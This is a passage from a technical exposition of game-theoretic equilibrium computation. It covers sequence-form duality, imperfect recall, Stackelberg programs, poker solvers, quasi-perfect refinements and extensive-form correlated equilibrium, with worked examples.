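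In this game, adding one equation fixes the system. It requires the player to answer "heads" with the same probability after both sequences. The equation is linear only because both sequences have probability 1, since the player had no real choice before forgetting.

Some kinds of forgetting do not harm a deviator. Suppose a player chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses S or T. A player who follows a pure plan can infer the first move from the plan, so remembering it would not help. In games with A-loss recall, every loss of memory can be traced to a player forgetting their own moves in this way. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) studies this class, in which a best response can be found in polynomial time. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) describes how to find one by splitting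 the information sets just enough to restore perfect recall and solving the refined game. A best plan in the refined game translates into a best plan in the original, so the refined game's flow equations give the correct maximum and the dual system built from them is exact. The forgotten coin game is outside this class because the player forgets an observation.

Even A-loss recall causes difficulty when the forgetful player is the one whose strategy x the designer is choosing. Čermák and colleagues proved that problems related to finding a maxmin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, are NP-hard in these games. They also give an example with rational payoffs whose solution requires irrational numbers. A linear program with rational data never requires them, so the difficulty lies in X, and dualising the deviator's problem cannot remove it. A later section covers a similar difficulty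 with mediators that forget.

A player may also forget whether they have already passed a decision. In the absentminded driver game, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997, a driver passes two identical exits and cannot tell them apart. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Of the two pure plans, always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit earns an expected (2/3)(1/3) × 4 + (2/3)(2/3) × 1 = 4/3. If Y contained only the pure plans and their averages, the test would calculate the best deviation's payoff as 1 and could accept a strategy from which the driver would gain by deviating. The test would then be unsound, which is worse than rejecting a safe strategy.

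A general repair is unlikely to exist. Once x is fixed, the other players' moves are equivalent to chance moves, so the deviator faces a one-player game. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that deciding whether a forgetful player can reach a given payoff in such a game is NP-hard. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that this problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The problem remains NP-hard even if one accepts any fixed error below 1/8, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

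If an exact dual system could be written down efficiently for every deviator with imperfect recall, solving it would answer these NP-hard questions in polynomial time. The flow equations of a refined game with perfect recall still give a conservative test, but it is hard to know how conservative. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) finds that computing how much a player would gain from perfect recall is also intractable. In the coin game, this gain is the difference between 2 and 4.

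Extra rules about which pure plans are allowed can have the same effect as forgetting. Suppose a deviator can place a device worth 1 at each of three sites, but no two devices can operate together. The obvious inequalities are y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, y₁ + y₃ ≤ 1 and y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1. They permit y = (½, ½, ½), which earns 1.5, although every allowed plan earns at most 1. Adding y₁ + y₂ + y₃ ≤ 1 gives the convex hull of the allowed plans. For complicated rules, there may be no known short list of inequalities that describes this hull.

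### Deviation sets that depend on the tested strategy

The tested strategy x can appear in the deviator's payoff, but not in the constraints on the deviator's plans. If the flow equations were Fy = f + Gx, the dual objective would be (f + Gx)ᵀv, which contains products of x and v. If x appeared in F, the products would appear in the inequalities Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx instead.

These products can reflect a real change in the shape of the problem. Suppose a firm stores x tonnes of a good in a depot, with x between 0 and 1.5, and an employee can steal any amount y up to x. Large stocks depress the black-market price, which is 3 − 2x per tonne. The firm wants the most profitable theft to earn at most 1. The dual conditions are

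v ≥ 3 − 2x, v ≥ 0, xv ≤ 1.

The employee's best option is to steal everything, for a profit of x(3 − 2x). This profit is 1 at x = 0.5, 1.125 at x = 0.75 and 1 again at x = 1, so the acceptable stocks are those up to 0.5 and those from 1 to 1.5. The gap between these ranges means the set is not convex. Linear inequalities always describe a convex set, and any projection of that set is also convex, so adding variables cannot make this problem linear.

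The sequence form avoids this difficulty in sequential games, even though the other players influence which information sets a deviator can reach, because its flow equations contain only the deviator's own probabilities. The probabilities of everyone else's moves enter through the payoff Aᵀx. A designer who can lock a door should therefore make the lock a move in the game tree rather than delete "open the door" from the deviator's plans with a probability that depends on x.

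### Requiring the maximum to be large

Suppose a guard watches site A with probability x and site B otherwise, and a thief earns 1 by going to the unwatched site. Going to A earns 1 − x on average and going to B earns x, so the thief's best value is the larger of the two. This value is at most 0.7 when x is between 0.3 and 0.7, which is a single interval. But suppose the guard wants to set a trap, and the thief will come only if the best value is at least 0.7. Then x must be at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. For example, x = 0.2 and x = 0.8 both work, but their average, 0.5, does not.

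An upper limit on a maximum has to hold for every plan, so the acceptable strategies form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. With a lower limit, only one plan has to meet it, so the acceptable strategies form a union of polyhedra, one for each pure plan.

Duality does not turn this union into a linear system. The minimum of fᵀv is at least c only if every feasible v has fᵀv ≥ c. If the solver only had to find one such v, it could pick one with large entries even if the minimum were below c. The primal would instead require a y with xᵀAy ≥ c, which is not linear because it multiplies x by y.

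The same difficulty arises when one player, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy and another, the follower, plays a best response. The leader's best commitment and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. The usual version, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent follower picks the response the leader prefers. An ordinary incentive constraint compares deviations with a compliance payoff bᵀx that is linear in x. In the Stackelberg problem, the follower's plan y is also unknown, and the leader's payoff depends on it. The constraint must therefore ensure that y is a best response, so the follower's payoff xᵀAy has to equal the most the follower can get against x.

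The dual variables can express this, but not linearly. Von Stengel shows that y and v are both optimal for the follower exactly when they are feasible and

yᵀ(Fᵀv − Aᵀx) = 0.

Neither factor has a negative entry, so the sum is zero only if every product in it is zero. For each sequence, then, either the sequence is unplayed or its dual inequality holds with equality. This complementarity condition gives two cases for each sequence, and the combinations of cases produce the union of polyhedra.

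In *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, Bošanský and Čermák (2015) turn these choices into two algorithms. They first write each dual inequality as an equation with a nonnegative slack variable s_σ, which measures how much the follower would lose by playing σ and continuing optimally. For a fixed pure plan of the follower, they set the slack to zero on every sequence in the plan. The resulting constraints are linear, and the leader strategies that satisfy them are exactly those against which the plan is a best response. The size of each linear program grows only linearly with the game tree, but there is one program for every pure plan.

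The second algorithm covers all the plans in a single program. It uses a variable y_σ for each of the follower's sequences, which must be 0 or 1, and adds the constraint

0 ≤ s_σ ≤ M(1 − y_σ),

where M is a large constant. If y_σ is 1, the slack has to be zero, and if y_σ is 0, the constraint has no practical effect. The leader's payoff still contains products of the two players' sequence probabilities. Since one factor is 0 or 1, the program can replace each product with a new variable that is no greater than either factor, and a condition on total probability stops these variables from being too small. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that some of its variables must be whole numbers.

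The slack conditions must cover every information set that the follower's plan can reach. Bošanský and Čermák warn that if one is missing, the continuation value there can grow freely and the program returns wrong results. An ordinary incentive constraint tolerates values that are too large, but a Stackelberg program needs exact values along the follower's plan because it uses the equalities to identify the follower's behaviour.

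Programs with whole-number variables can be slow to solve in the worst case. Letchford and Conitzer proved in 2010 that finding a Stackelberg equilibrium is NP-hard in sequential games with imperfect information and chance moves. The mixed-integer program shows that the problem is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. In practice, this compact program is still much faster than the older method of listing all pure strategies. Bošanský and Čermák tested both on a game in which two patrols try to intercept an intruder crossing a network. With five steps, the older method took 7,764 seconds and the mixed-integer program took 676. With six steps, only the mixed-integer program finished, after about 6.3 hours. On random games with 4,000 follower plans, the older method took more than 80 minutes and the mixed-integer program took 225 milliseconds.

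The constraint becomes linear again if the leader can also send recommendations to the follower. The follower's prescribed moves are then part of the distribution the leader chooses, so the payoff from obeying is linear in the unknowns. *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cermak, Bosansky and colleagues, 2016) gives a linear program for this version in games without chance moves. Its algorithm solves the program repeatedly with additional restrictions until it reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium without recommendations. The paper reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude over the best earlier algorithm.

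### Curved deviation sets

A deviation set can be convex without being a polytope. For example, an auditor might detect any plan farther than r from the prescribed plan ȳ, which limits the deviator to plans y within that distance. If nothing else restricts y, the best deviation value is xᵀAȳ + r‖Aᵀx‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Requiring this value to be at most bᵀx gives a constraint on x that is convex but not linear.

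Conic duality covers many such sets. It replaces the condition y ≥ 0 with y ∈ K, where K is a closed convex cone, a set that contains all sums and nonnegative multiples of its members. The dual inequality Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx becomes the requirement that Fᵀv − Aᵀx have a nonnegative inner product with every vector in K. Weak duality still holds because its proof uses only this property, so the test is still sound, but strong duality can fail.

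Consider the problem

maximise y₂ subject to √(y₁² + y₂²) ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ 1.

The length of the vector (y₁, y₂) is never less than y₁, and it equals y₁ only if y₂ = 0 and y₁ ≥ 0. The maximum is therefore 0. To get a dual bound, take multipliers p, q, s with p ≥ √(q² + s²) for the curved constraint, and u ≥ 0 for the other one. Every feasible y then satisfies

y₂ ≤ y₂ + (p + q)y₁ + sy₂ + u(1 − y₂).

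The right-hand side is a constant only if p + q = 0 and 1 + s − u = 0. The first equation gives p = −q, and then p ≥ √(q² + s²) forces s to be 0. The second equation then gives u = 1, so the best dual bound is 1. The difference between 0 and 1 is a duality gap. With a limit of 0.5, the dual test would reject a safe strategy.

The gap appears because relaxing the curved constraint even slightly can greatly change the maximum. If the constraint's right-hand side were y₁ + 0.001 instead of y₁, the deviator could reach y₂ = 1 by choosing y₁ = 500. The dual bound reflects what the deviator can achieve under arbitrarily small relaxations.

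Slater's condition rules such cases out. It requires a point that satisfies all the constraints, with strict inequality in the curved ones. If such a point exists and the maximum is finite, some dual solution attains the same value. The example has no such point, because the length of (y₁, y₂) is never strictly less than y₁. In the auditor's problem, ȳ lies strictly inside the ball, so the condition holds even if y must also satisfy the flow equations and sign conditions.

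A duality gap can't occur if Y is bounded and non-empty, but without Slater's condition the dual may not attain its optimal value. If we add the constraint y₁ ≤ 10 to the example, there are dual bounds arbitrarily close to 0 but none equal to 0. The test therefore still rejects a safe strategy when the limit is exactly 0, but accepts it with any positive tolerance. Rewriting the curved constraint as y₂ = 0 and y₁ ≥ 0 removes this problem, so it comes from how the constraints describe Y, not from the set itself.

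### Infinitely many actions

Suppose the deviator can choose any number t between 0 and 1, such as a price. This decision still has a single continuation value v, but v must satisfy v ≥ u(x,t) for every t, where u is the payoff. Duality removes the need to list combinations of moves across information sets, but it leaves infinitely many constraints at this one. A best deviation may also not exist. If the payoff is t for t below 1 and zero at t = 1, the deviator can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. A best deviation does exist when payoffs are continuous and the range of actions is closed and bounded.

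Checking only a finite grid of actions makes the test unsound, because the best deviation may lie between two grid points. The error is easy to bound if the payoff cannot change too quickly. For example, if the payoff changes by at most 2 per unit of t and the grid points are 0.01 apart, every action is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the test underestimates the best payoff by at most 0.01. Lowering the limit by 0.01 makes the test sound, but it then rejects some strategies that are barely safe. If the payoff is a polynomial in t, the constraint has an exact finite reformulation that uses matrix conditions instead of linear inequalities. With infinitely many information sets, v itself becomes a function, and strong duality requires further assumptions.

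### Actions that are sometimes unavailable

*Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies players who have a finite list of actions, some of which chance may remove before each decision. It begins with games of a single simultaneous move, in which each player sees which of their own actions are available and then picks one. A full strategy specifies what to do for each possible set of available actions, and with n actions there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets.

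If availability is independent across players, expected payoffs depend only on how often each player uses each action overall. The possible frequency vectors form a convex set with only n coordinates, one for each action. In a best deviation, the player ranks the actions by payoff and always takes the highest-ranked one available. In a game with two actions, where heads is always available and tails is available with probability λ, the player can use tails with any probability up to λ. If the designer could choose λ, the deviation set would depend on the tested strategy, and products would appear in the dual.

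A set described by few coordinates may still need many inequalities. The direct dual system has one continuation value for each subset of actions. Schwarz and colleagues represent a single strategy compactly, using n weights. They prove that a player who chooses among the available actions in proportion to their weights can approximate any achievable vector of frequencies as closely as desired. In their variant of rock-paper-scissors, one player has the weights ½, ⅓ and ⅙. When rock is unavailable, the player chooses paper with probability ⅔ and scissors with probability ⅓. These probabilities are ratios of weights, so the frequencies are not linear in the weights, and the representation does not give a polytope Y to dualise.

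The sequential version comes closer. In *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026), Schwarz and colleagues assume that action availability is independent across information sets and players, and that players learn it only when they reach a decision. A player then loses nothing by ignoring which actions were available earlier, so all situations that differ only in past availability can be merged. The player's decisions then form a graph in which several paths can lead to the same point.

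The merged graph has its own flow equations. Schwarz and colleagues add up the incoming probabilities without weights, which is enough to recover a strategy from its vector. A dual system also needs the payoff to be linear in that vector, which requires multiplying each incoming probability by the known chance of the availability set it comes from. With these weights, the graph gives an exact deviation polytope.

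How much merging saves depends on whether the game is deep or wide. For example, a player who makes four decisions in a row, with three actions at each and a separate information set after each choice, has 120 non-empty sequences in the original game. If any non-empty subset of actions may be available at each decision, listing every history of availability raises this to 22,620, and merging reduces it to 480. But even after merging, each decision needs a separate entry for every action in every subset, so a single decision with 20 actions needs 10,485,760 entries.

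In the paper's experiments on one-move games, this soon becomes a practical limit. Given 360 seconds and the sequence-form linear program with all subsets listed, a commercial solver could handle only games with up to 11 actions per player. In the same time, the paper's learning algorithm found approximate equilibria of games with 350 actions per player, using only random samples of which actions were available.

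## Zero-sum games and why general Nash equilibria do not fit

An incentive constraint needs a limit bᵀx, the payoff from complying. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, that limit is unnecessary. The player who chooses x wants the opponent's best deviation value to be as small as possible, and so looks for

min over x in X of max over y in Y of xᵀAy.

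Game theorists first used the dual replacement on this problem.

### The minimax program

Here X is the set of realisation plans of the player who chooses x. It has flow equations of its own, written Ex = e with x ≥ 0. Replacing the inner maximum by its dual puts a minimum over v inside a minimum over x, and the two merge into one linear program:

minimise fᵀv subject to Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

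By weak duality, an opponent who faces a feasible x can earn at most fᵀv. The lowest such bound is the value of the game. The program has one variable for each sequence of the player who chooses x and one for each row of F. The matrix A has no more nonzero entries than the tree has leaves. The program's size is therefore linear in the size of the game tree, as von Stengel notes.

The signal game becomes zero-sum if the player who picks the signal and the number loses whatever the guesser earns. The program then minimises v₁ subject to the same inequalities as before, without the limit of 4. Since the four probabilities add up to 1, adding the four inequalities for the guesses gives 2v_A + 2v_B ≥ 6. The inequality for entering, v₁ ≥ v_A + v_B, then gives v₁ ≥ 3. The plan x = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) with v_A = v_B = 1.5 reaches this bound, so the minimum is 3. Always sending A, with both numbers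 equally likely, also achieves this minimum.

The multipliers that prove the bound also describe a strategy. The inequality for entering has weight 1 and each guess has weight ½, so the guesser enters and then guesses 1 or 2 with equal probability. This earns 3 against every x. In general, the dual of the minimax program is

maximise eᵀw subject to Eᵀw ≤ Ay, Fy = f, y ≥ 0,

and it finds the highest payoff that the opponent can guarantee. Strong duality makes the two guarantees equal, which is the minimax theorem. Solvers usually return a primal and a dual solution together, and these two plans form a Nash equilibrium. Von Neumann and Dantzig noticed the connection in the late 1940s, for games written as a table of pure strategies.

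### From a list of strategies to a short program

The sequential version first appeared in a three-page note by Romanovskii (also spelled Romanovsky), *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962). "Complete memory" means perfect recall. Romanovskii turned the game tree into a matrix game whose strategies must satisfy linear constraints. According to von Stengel, English-speaking researchers long overlooked this result, along with a 1970 paper in which Yanovskaya weakened the perfect-recall assumption.

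*Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* (Wilson, 1972) kept pure strategies but generated them from the game tree only as needed during the computation. *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Ponssard, 1974) formulated games with incomplete information as linear programs whose primal and dual variables are the players' move-by-move strategies.

Koller and Megiddo (1992), in *The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form*, went half of the way to the minimax program. They described one player by sequences and flow equations but still considered the other player's pure strategies. In the notation used here, their program is

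minimise t subject to xᵀAy ≤ t for every pure plan y, Ex = e, x ≥ 0.

The linear program has few variables, but the number of inequalities can be exponential. Koller and Megiddo solved it with the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm that requires only a way to find a violated constraint, not the full list of constraints. Backward induction provides this by finding the opponent's best plan against the proposed x. If that plan earns more than t, its inequality is violated. The procedure takes polynomial time.

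In 1994, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel removed the need to list exponentially many inequalities. They described both players' strategies by sequences of moves and replaced the opponent's problem with its dual, which left only one inequality per sequence. An ordinary solver could then solve the entire program at once.

### Poker programs

Poker became the main test, and in 1997 Koller and Pfeffer solved poker games with up to 140,000 nodes. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) describes two larger applications. Billings and colleagues solved several simplified versions of two-player Texas Hold'em, each with roughly ten million positions, and used the results to build a poker-playing program. Gilpin and Sandholm solved Rhode Island Hold'em, a smaller poker game whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Their software first merged strategically equivalent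 situations, which loses nothing, and then solved the linear program for the reduced game.

Two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes has around 10¹⁸ nodes, far too many to write down. The flow equations take up little space, and the size of the program usually comes from the payoff matrix A, as *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games* (2021) points out. Even when a game fits in memory, the solver may run out of it. Interior-point solvers, which were the fastest for these programs in the 2000s, could need several orders of magnitude more memory than the game.

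### Poor play after an opponent's mistake

An optimal x guarantees the value of the game, but it may still contain bad moves. If player 2 loses whatever player 1 earns in the small game with L and R, player 2's program minimises v₁ under the same inequalities as before: v₁ must be at least 3 and at least v₂, and v₂ must be at least 6x_r and at least 2x_l + 5x_r.

The value is 3, because player 1 can always take 3 by playing R. Player 2 can hold player 1 to this value by playing r with any probability x_r up to 1/3. But r is a bad move, since player 2 loses more with r than with l whether player 1 continues with S or T. If player 1 mistakenly plays L, always playing l limits player 2's loss to 2, while playing r one time in three allows a loss of 3. Both strategies are optimal in the program, because lowering v₂ below 3 only makes the inequality v₁ ≥ v₂ slack and does not improve the objective.

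Real software returns such strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game called Guess-the-Ace, in which a dealer shuffles 52 cards and player 1 either stops the game or offers player 2 $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2 should say no. Gambit, a software tool for game theory, used the linear program of Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel and returned an equilibrium in which player 2 always says yes. Against that strategy, player 1 would lose about $19 on average by making the offer, instead of about $981, but would lose nothing by stopping. Player 1 therefore stops in either case, so player 2's bad answer doesn't change the value of the game.

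Koller and Pfeffer had noticed the problem in their own software. If a player is certain to win $1 and the opponent then blunders, offering a chance to win $10,000, the player may still take the $1 when following an optimal strategy. Alex Selby found essentially the same fault in his analysis of a simplified version of Texas Hold'em.

The bad move can also come at a decision that the players reach. Miltersen and Sørensen added the option of a raise to Kuhn's three-card poker. In the equilibrium that Gambit found, player 1 checks with an ace, and player 2, holding a queen, bluffs with probability 1/3. Player 1 then calls instead of raising, even though player 1 certainly has the best card. Raising earns nothing extra against optimal play, because a sensible opponent would fold. It would earn more only if the opponent wrongly called, and the program gives that possibility no weight.

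Game theorists have proposed several refinements of Nash equilibrium to exclude such play. A sequential equilibrium requires each player to respond optimally at every information set, given consistent beliefs about how play got there. This rules out the wrong answer in Guess-the-Ace. In a two-player game, a normal-form perfect equilibrium is an equilibrium in which neither player uses a dominated strategy, meaning a strategy that some other strategy sometimes beats and never does worse than. This rules out calling with the ace, because raising dominates it. Neither condition implies the other, but van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium satisfies both.

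### Repairing the program with small mistakes

In *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game*, Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) repair the program by forcing both players to make occasional mistakes. They choose a small ε > 0 and require every sequence of n moves to have probability at least εⁿ, which makes every information set reachable. They then solve the changed game and let ε shrink to zero.

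Write |σ| for the number of moves in a sequence σ, and s_σ for the slack in its dual inequality. The perturbed program is

minimise fᵀv − (the sum over σ of ε^|σ| s_σ)

subject to Fᵀv = Aᵀx + s, s ≥ 0, Ex = e, and x_τ ≥ ε^|τ| for every sequence τ of the player who chooses x.

As in the Stackelberg programs, s_σ is the loss from playing σ. An opponent who has to play σ with probability at least ε^|σ| loses at least ε^|σ| s_σ, and the objective subtracts that amount. The player now gains by increasing how much the opponent loses from mistakes.

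After substituting for s, the continuation value v_I of an opponent's information set I has the weight εᵈ − mεᵈ⁺¹ in the objective, where d is the number of moves the opponent has made before reaching I and m is the number of moves available there. This weight is positive for small ε, whereas in the original program only v₀ had a positive weight. The perturbed program therefore pushes down every continuation value, much as minimising the sum of V(s) does in a Markov decision process.

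In the small game, as long as x_r is at most 1/3, the new objective equals 3 − ε + 3εx_r plus terms of order ε². Player 2 therefore reduces x_r to its minimum, ε, and in the limit always plays l. The value in the original game is still 3 after the repair.

One has to calculate the local probabilities before taking the limit. Suppose a sequence has probability ε and one of its continuations has probability ε − ε². Both go to 0 as ε does, so dividing their limits would give 0/0. Dividing first gives 1 − ε, so the player should make that move with probability 1 in the limit.

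For zero-sum games, Miltersen and Sørensen prove that this method can find a quasi-perfect equilibrium in polynomial time. Their proof fixes ε at a value so small that reducing it further cannot change which variables are positive in the solution. If the program has n equations and no coefficient larger than V in absolute value, they use

ε = ½ n⁻ⁿ⁻¹ V⁻²ⁿ⁻¹.

With ten equations and V = 10, this is 5 × 10⁻³³. With a million equations, the number has more than six million zeros after the decimal point, so the method is useless in practice.

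Their practical version runs the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and treats ε as a symbol rather than giving it a value. It compares polynomials in ε by their constant terms first, then by their coefficients of ε, and so on. The simplex method can take exponential time in the worst case, but the numbers stay manageable. On three-card poker with a raise, a preliminary implementation took 6 seconds with exact arithmetic, compared with 75 seconds for Gambit's procedure for sequential equilibria.

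The repaired strategies guard against the opponent's future mistakes but not the player's own. Suppose a player can take a safe payoff at once, or choose a risky move that gives the same payoff unless the player blunders on the next move. The perturbed game requires the two-move sequence "risky, then blunder" to have probability at least ε², however often the player chooses the risky move. The player can therefore choose the risky move more often without lowering the expected payoff. If every move had to have probability at least ε, as in Selten's older notion of extensive-form perfect equilibrium, choosing the risky move more often would lead to more blunders, so the player would choose the safe payoff.

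Mertens constructed a two-player voting game in which every extensive-form perfect equilibrium uses a dominated strategy, which quasi-perfection never allows. Selten's notion is therefore not simply a stricter and better one. In 2006, Miltersen and Sørensen left open whether some other refinements could be computed in polynomial time. Ganzfried's 2026 program gives a polynomial-time method for a related refinement, extensive-form proper equilibrium, which also limits how often players make mistakes.

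### Why general-sum equilibria do not form a polytope

Now let the two players have separate payoffs, xᵀBy for the player with plan x and xᵀAy for the player with plan y. The pair (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player has a profitable deviation. Dualising both maxima gives

- Fᵀv ≥ Aᵀx and fᵀv ≤ xᵀAy
- Eᵀu ≥ By and eᵀu ≤ xᵀBy.

The inequalities on the left are linear, but the limits on the right are not, because the payoff from complying, xᵀAy, is a product of the two unknown plans. If y were fixed in advance, this payoff would have the form bᵀx with b = Ay, and the test of whether y is a best reply to x would be an ordinary incentive constraint.

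Zero-sum games escape the difficulty because the two products cancel. Weak duality already makes fᵀv at least xᵀAy and eᵀu at least xᵀBy, so the two limits hold exactly when their sum does:

fᵀv + eᵀu ≤ xᵀ(A + B)y.

In a zero-sum game, A + B = 0, so the right-hand side is zero. The remaining constraints are linear in x, y, u and v, so the equilibria form a polytope. In a general-sum game, the right-hand side still contains the product of x and y, which makes the constraint nonlinear.

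The product can be written as a complementarity condition for each player, like the follower's condition in a Stackelberg problem:

yᵀ(Fᵀv − Aᵀx) = 0 and xᵀ(Eᵀu − By) = 0.

Together with the linear constraints, these conditions form a linear complementarity problem. As with the follower's condition, each sequence has two cases, and choosing one case for every sequence gives a polytope that may be empty. The set of equilibria is the union of these polytopes. The Gambit manual likewise describes the equilibria of a two-player game as a union of convex sets.

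The small game shows that the union need not be convex. Player 1's payoffs are as before. In von Stengel's original version, player 2 receives 4 after R, 1 after l and S, 2 after r and T, and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, player 1 plays R and player 2 would answer L with l. In another, player 1 plays L, then chooses S with probability 2/3, while player 2 plays r with probability 2/3. Player 1 earns 4 there, and both players are indifferent between the moves they mix.

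Averaging the two pairs of plans gives x_l = 2/3 and x_r = 1/3 for player 2, and y_R = 1/2, y_LS = 1/3 and y_LT = 1/6 for player 1. Against this x, player 1 earns 3 from R, 2 from "L then S" and 3 from "L then T". The averaged plan earns

½ × 3 + ⅓ × 2 + ⅙ × 3 = 8/3,

so player 1 could gain 1/3 by always playing R. The average of two equilibria is not an equilibrium, so no system of linear inequalities can describe the equilibria of this game, even with extra variables.

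Von Stengel also analyses a game in table form with almost the same payoffs, except that player 2's payoff after R falls from 4 to 3 if player 2 has chosen r. This game has exactly three equilibria, all isolated. Lemke and Howson proved in 1964 that every two-player game in table form has an odd number of equilibria, except in degenerate games, where a strategy has unusually many best replies.

The sequence form still helps here because it keeps the complementarity problem small. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996) solve this problem with Lemke's algorithm in *Efficient computation of equilibria for extensive two person games*. The algorithm adds one artificial variable that makes the constraints easy to satisfy. It then moves from one corner solution to the next, exchanging one variable at a time, until the artificial variable reaches zero and the solution is an equilibrium.

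In *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2000) interpret the artificial variable as the weight that the players still put on the arbitrary pair of plans from which the computation starts. If these starting plans give every move a positive probability, the algorithm ends at a normal-form perfect equilibrium. Miltersen and Sørensen's perturbation also works with Lemke's algorithm, and leads to a quasi-perfect equilibrium.

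These algorithms find one equilibrium and can take exponential time in the worst case. Choosing among equilibria is harder. Gilboa and Zemel proved in 1989 that finding an equilibrium with the largest total payoff is NP-hard, even for games in table form. The total payoff at an equilibrium is eᵀu + fᵀv, which is linear in the dual variables, so the difficulty comes from the shape of the feasible set. If a mediator chooses the joint probabilities of both players' moves instead of two separate plans, the payoff from complying and the incentive constraints become linear again.

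## Correlated play: one dual system for each recommendation

A mediator is a device or party that recommends moves to the players but cannot enforce them. A traffic light is one example, since each driver obeys it because the crossing traffic has been told the opposite. Before play begins, the mediator draws a pure strategy for every player from a joint distribution that all the players know. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974.

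In Aumann's version of correlated equilibrium, each player receives a complete plan before the first move. *Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defines an equilibrium (EFCE) in which each recommended move is in a sealed envelope, which the player may open only on reaching the information set where the move applies. A player who disobeys receives no further recommendations. Because players know less when they decide whether to obey, the mediator can get them to follow recommendations they might reject if they knew the whole plan. Every correlated equilibrium is also an EFCE, but the converse is false.

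### Joint probabilities in place of products

A small game from von Stengel and Forges shows the difference. Player 1 chooses a good product, G, or a bad one, B, and then sends the signal X or Y. Player 2 sees only the signal, then accepts or refuses the product. If player 2 accepts a good product, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 10. If player 2 accepts a bad one, they get 6 and 0. If player 2 refuses, they always get 0 and 6.

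Suppose the mediator always recommends G and tosses a fair coin to choose the signal. Player 2 should accept the chosen signal and refuse the other one.

A correlation plan ξ describes such a scheme by joint probabilities. For a sequence σ of player 1 and a sequence τ of player 2, the entry ξ(σ,τ) is the probability that the mediator's draw recommends every move in both. Write a_X for accepting after X and r_X for refusing after X, and likewise for Y. The main entries are

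| | a_X | r_X | a_Y | r_Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| GX | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| GY | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The rows for GX and GY add up to the row for G, because a recommendation of G always comes with one of the two signals. All rows that begin with B are zero.

The plan has entries only for relevant pairs of sequences. A pair is relevant if one of the sequences is empty, or if some path in the tree passes through both information sets where the sequences end. The pair (GX, a_Y) is relevant although no play of the game contains both moves. Its entry is the probability that the mediator recommends X to player 1 while player 2 would have accepted Y. Player 1 needs this probability to judge whether sending Y instead would be profitable.

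In the Nash problem, the probability of reaching a leaf was a product of two unknowns, one from each player's plan. It is now a single unknown, an entry of ξ, multiplied by the known probability of any chance moves. Player 1's payoff from complying is

4ξ(GX,a_X) + 4ξ(GY,a_Y) + 6ξ(BX,a_X) + 6ξ(BY,a_Y),

which is linear in ξ and equals 4 for the plan in the table. Two independent strategies could never produce this table, because all the rows would then be multiples of one another. Under the mediator's plan, the row for GX differs from the row for GY, so the signal recommended to player 1 carries information about what player 2 will do.

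### Obeying until a trigger

A trigger is the recommendation at which a deviating player stops complying. In 2008, Gordon and colleagues introduced the trigger agent, an imaginary player who obeys until the mediator recommends a particular move at a particular information set I, then follows their own plan until the game ends. Let ρ be the sequence that ends with the recommended move at I.

Testing triggers one at a time is enough, even if a deviator plans to disobey at several. Disobedience ends the recommendations, so at most one trigger takes effect in any single play. The total gain is therefore the sum of the gains at each trigger, weighted by their probabilities, and it cannot be positive if none of those gains is.

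Once the trigger has occurred, player 1 knows that the mediator has recommended ρ to them, and must work out what player 2 has probably been told. Row ρ of the correlation plan contains the answer. Dividing the row by ξ(ρ,∅), the overall probability of the trigger, would give the posterior probabilities of player 2's sequences. As with continuation values, the test leaves out this division, which would only scale the payoffs from obeying and from disobeying by the same factor. So the undivided row takes the place that x had in the original incentive constraint, and the test for one trigger is

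max over y in Y_ρ of ξᵀA_ρ y ≤ b_ρᵀξ.

Here Y_ρ is the set of deviation plans that start at I with probability 1. The left-hand side includes every leaf below I, and the right-hand side includes the payoff from continuing to obey after the recommended move. A pure plan attains the maximum, as in any incentive constraint. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) also notes this for the EFCE.

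In the example, when the mediator recommends G, player 1 does best by complying, which earns 4. Switching to B forfeits the second envelope, so player 1 has to guess which signal player 2 will accept and earns 6 × ½ = 3 on average. Keeping G but guessing the signal earns 4 × ½ = 2 on average.

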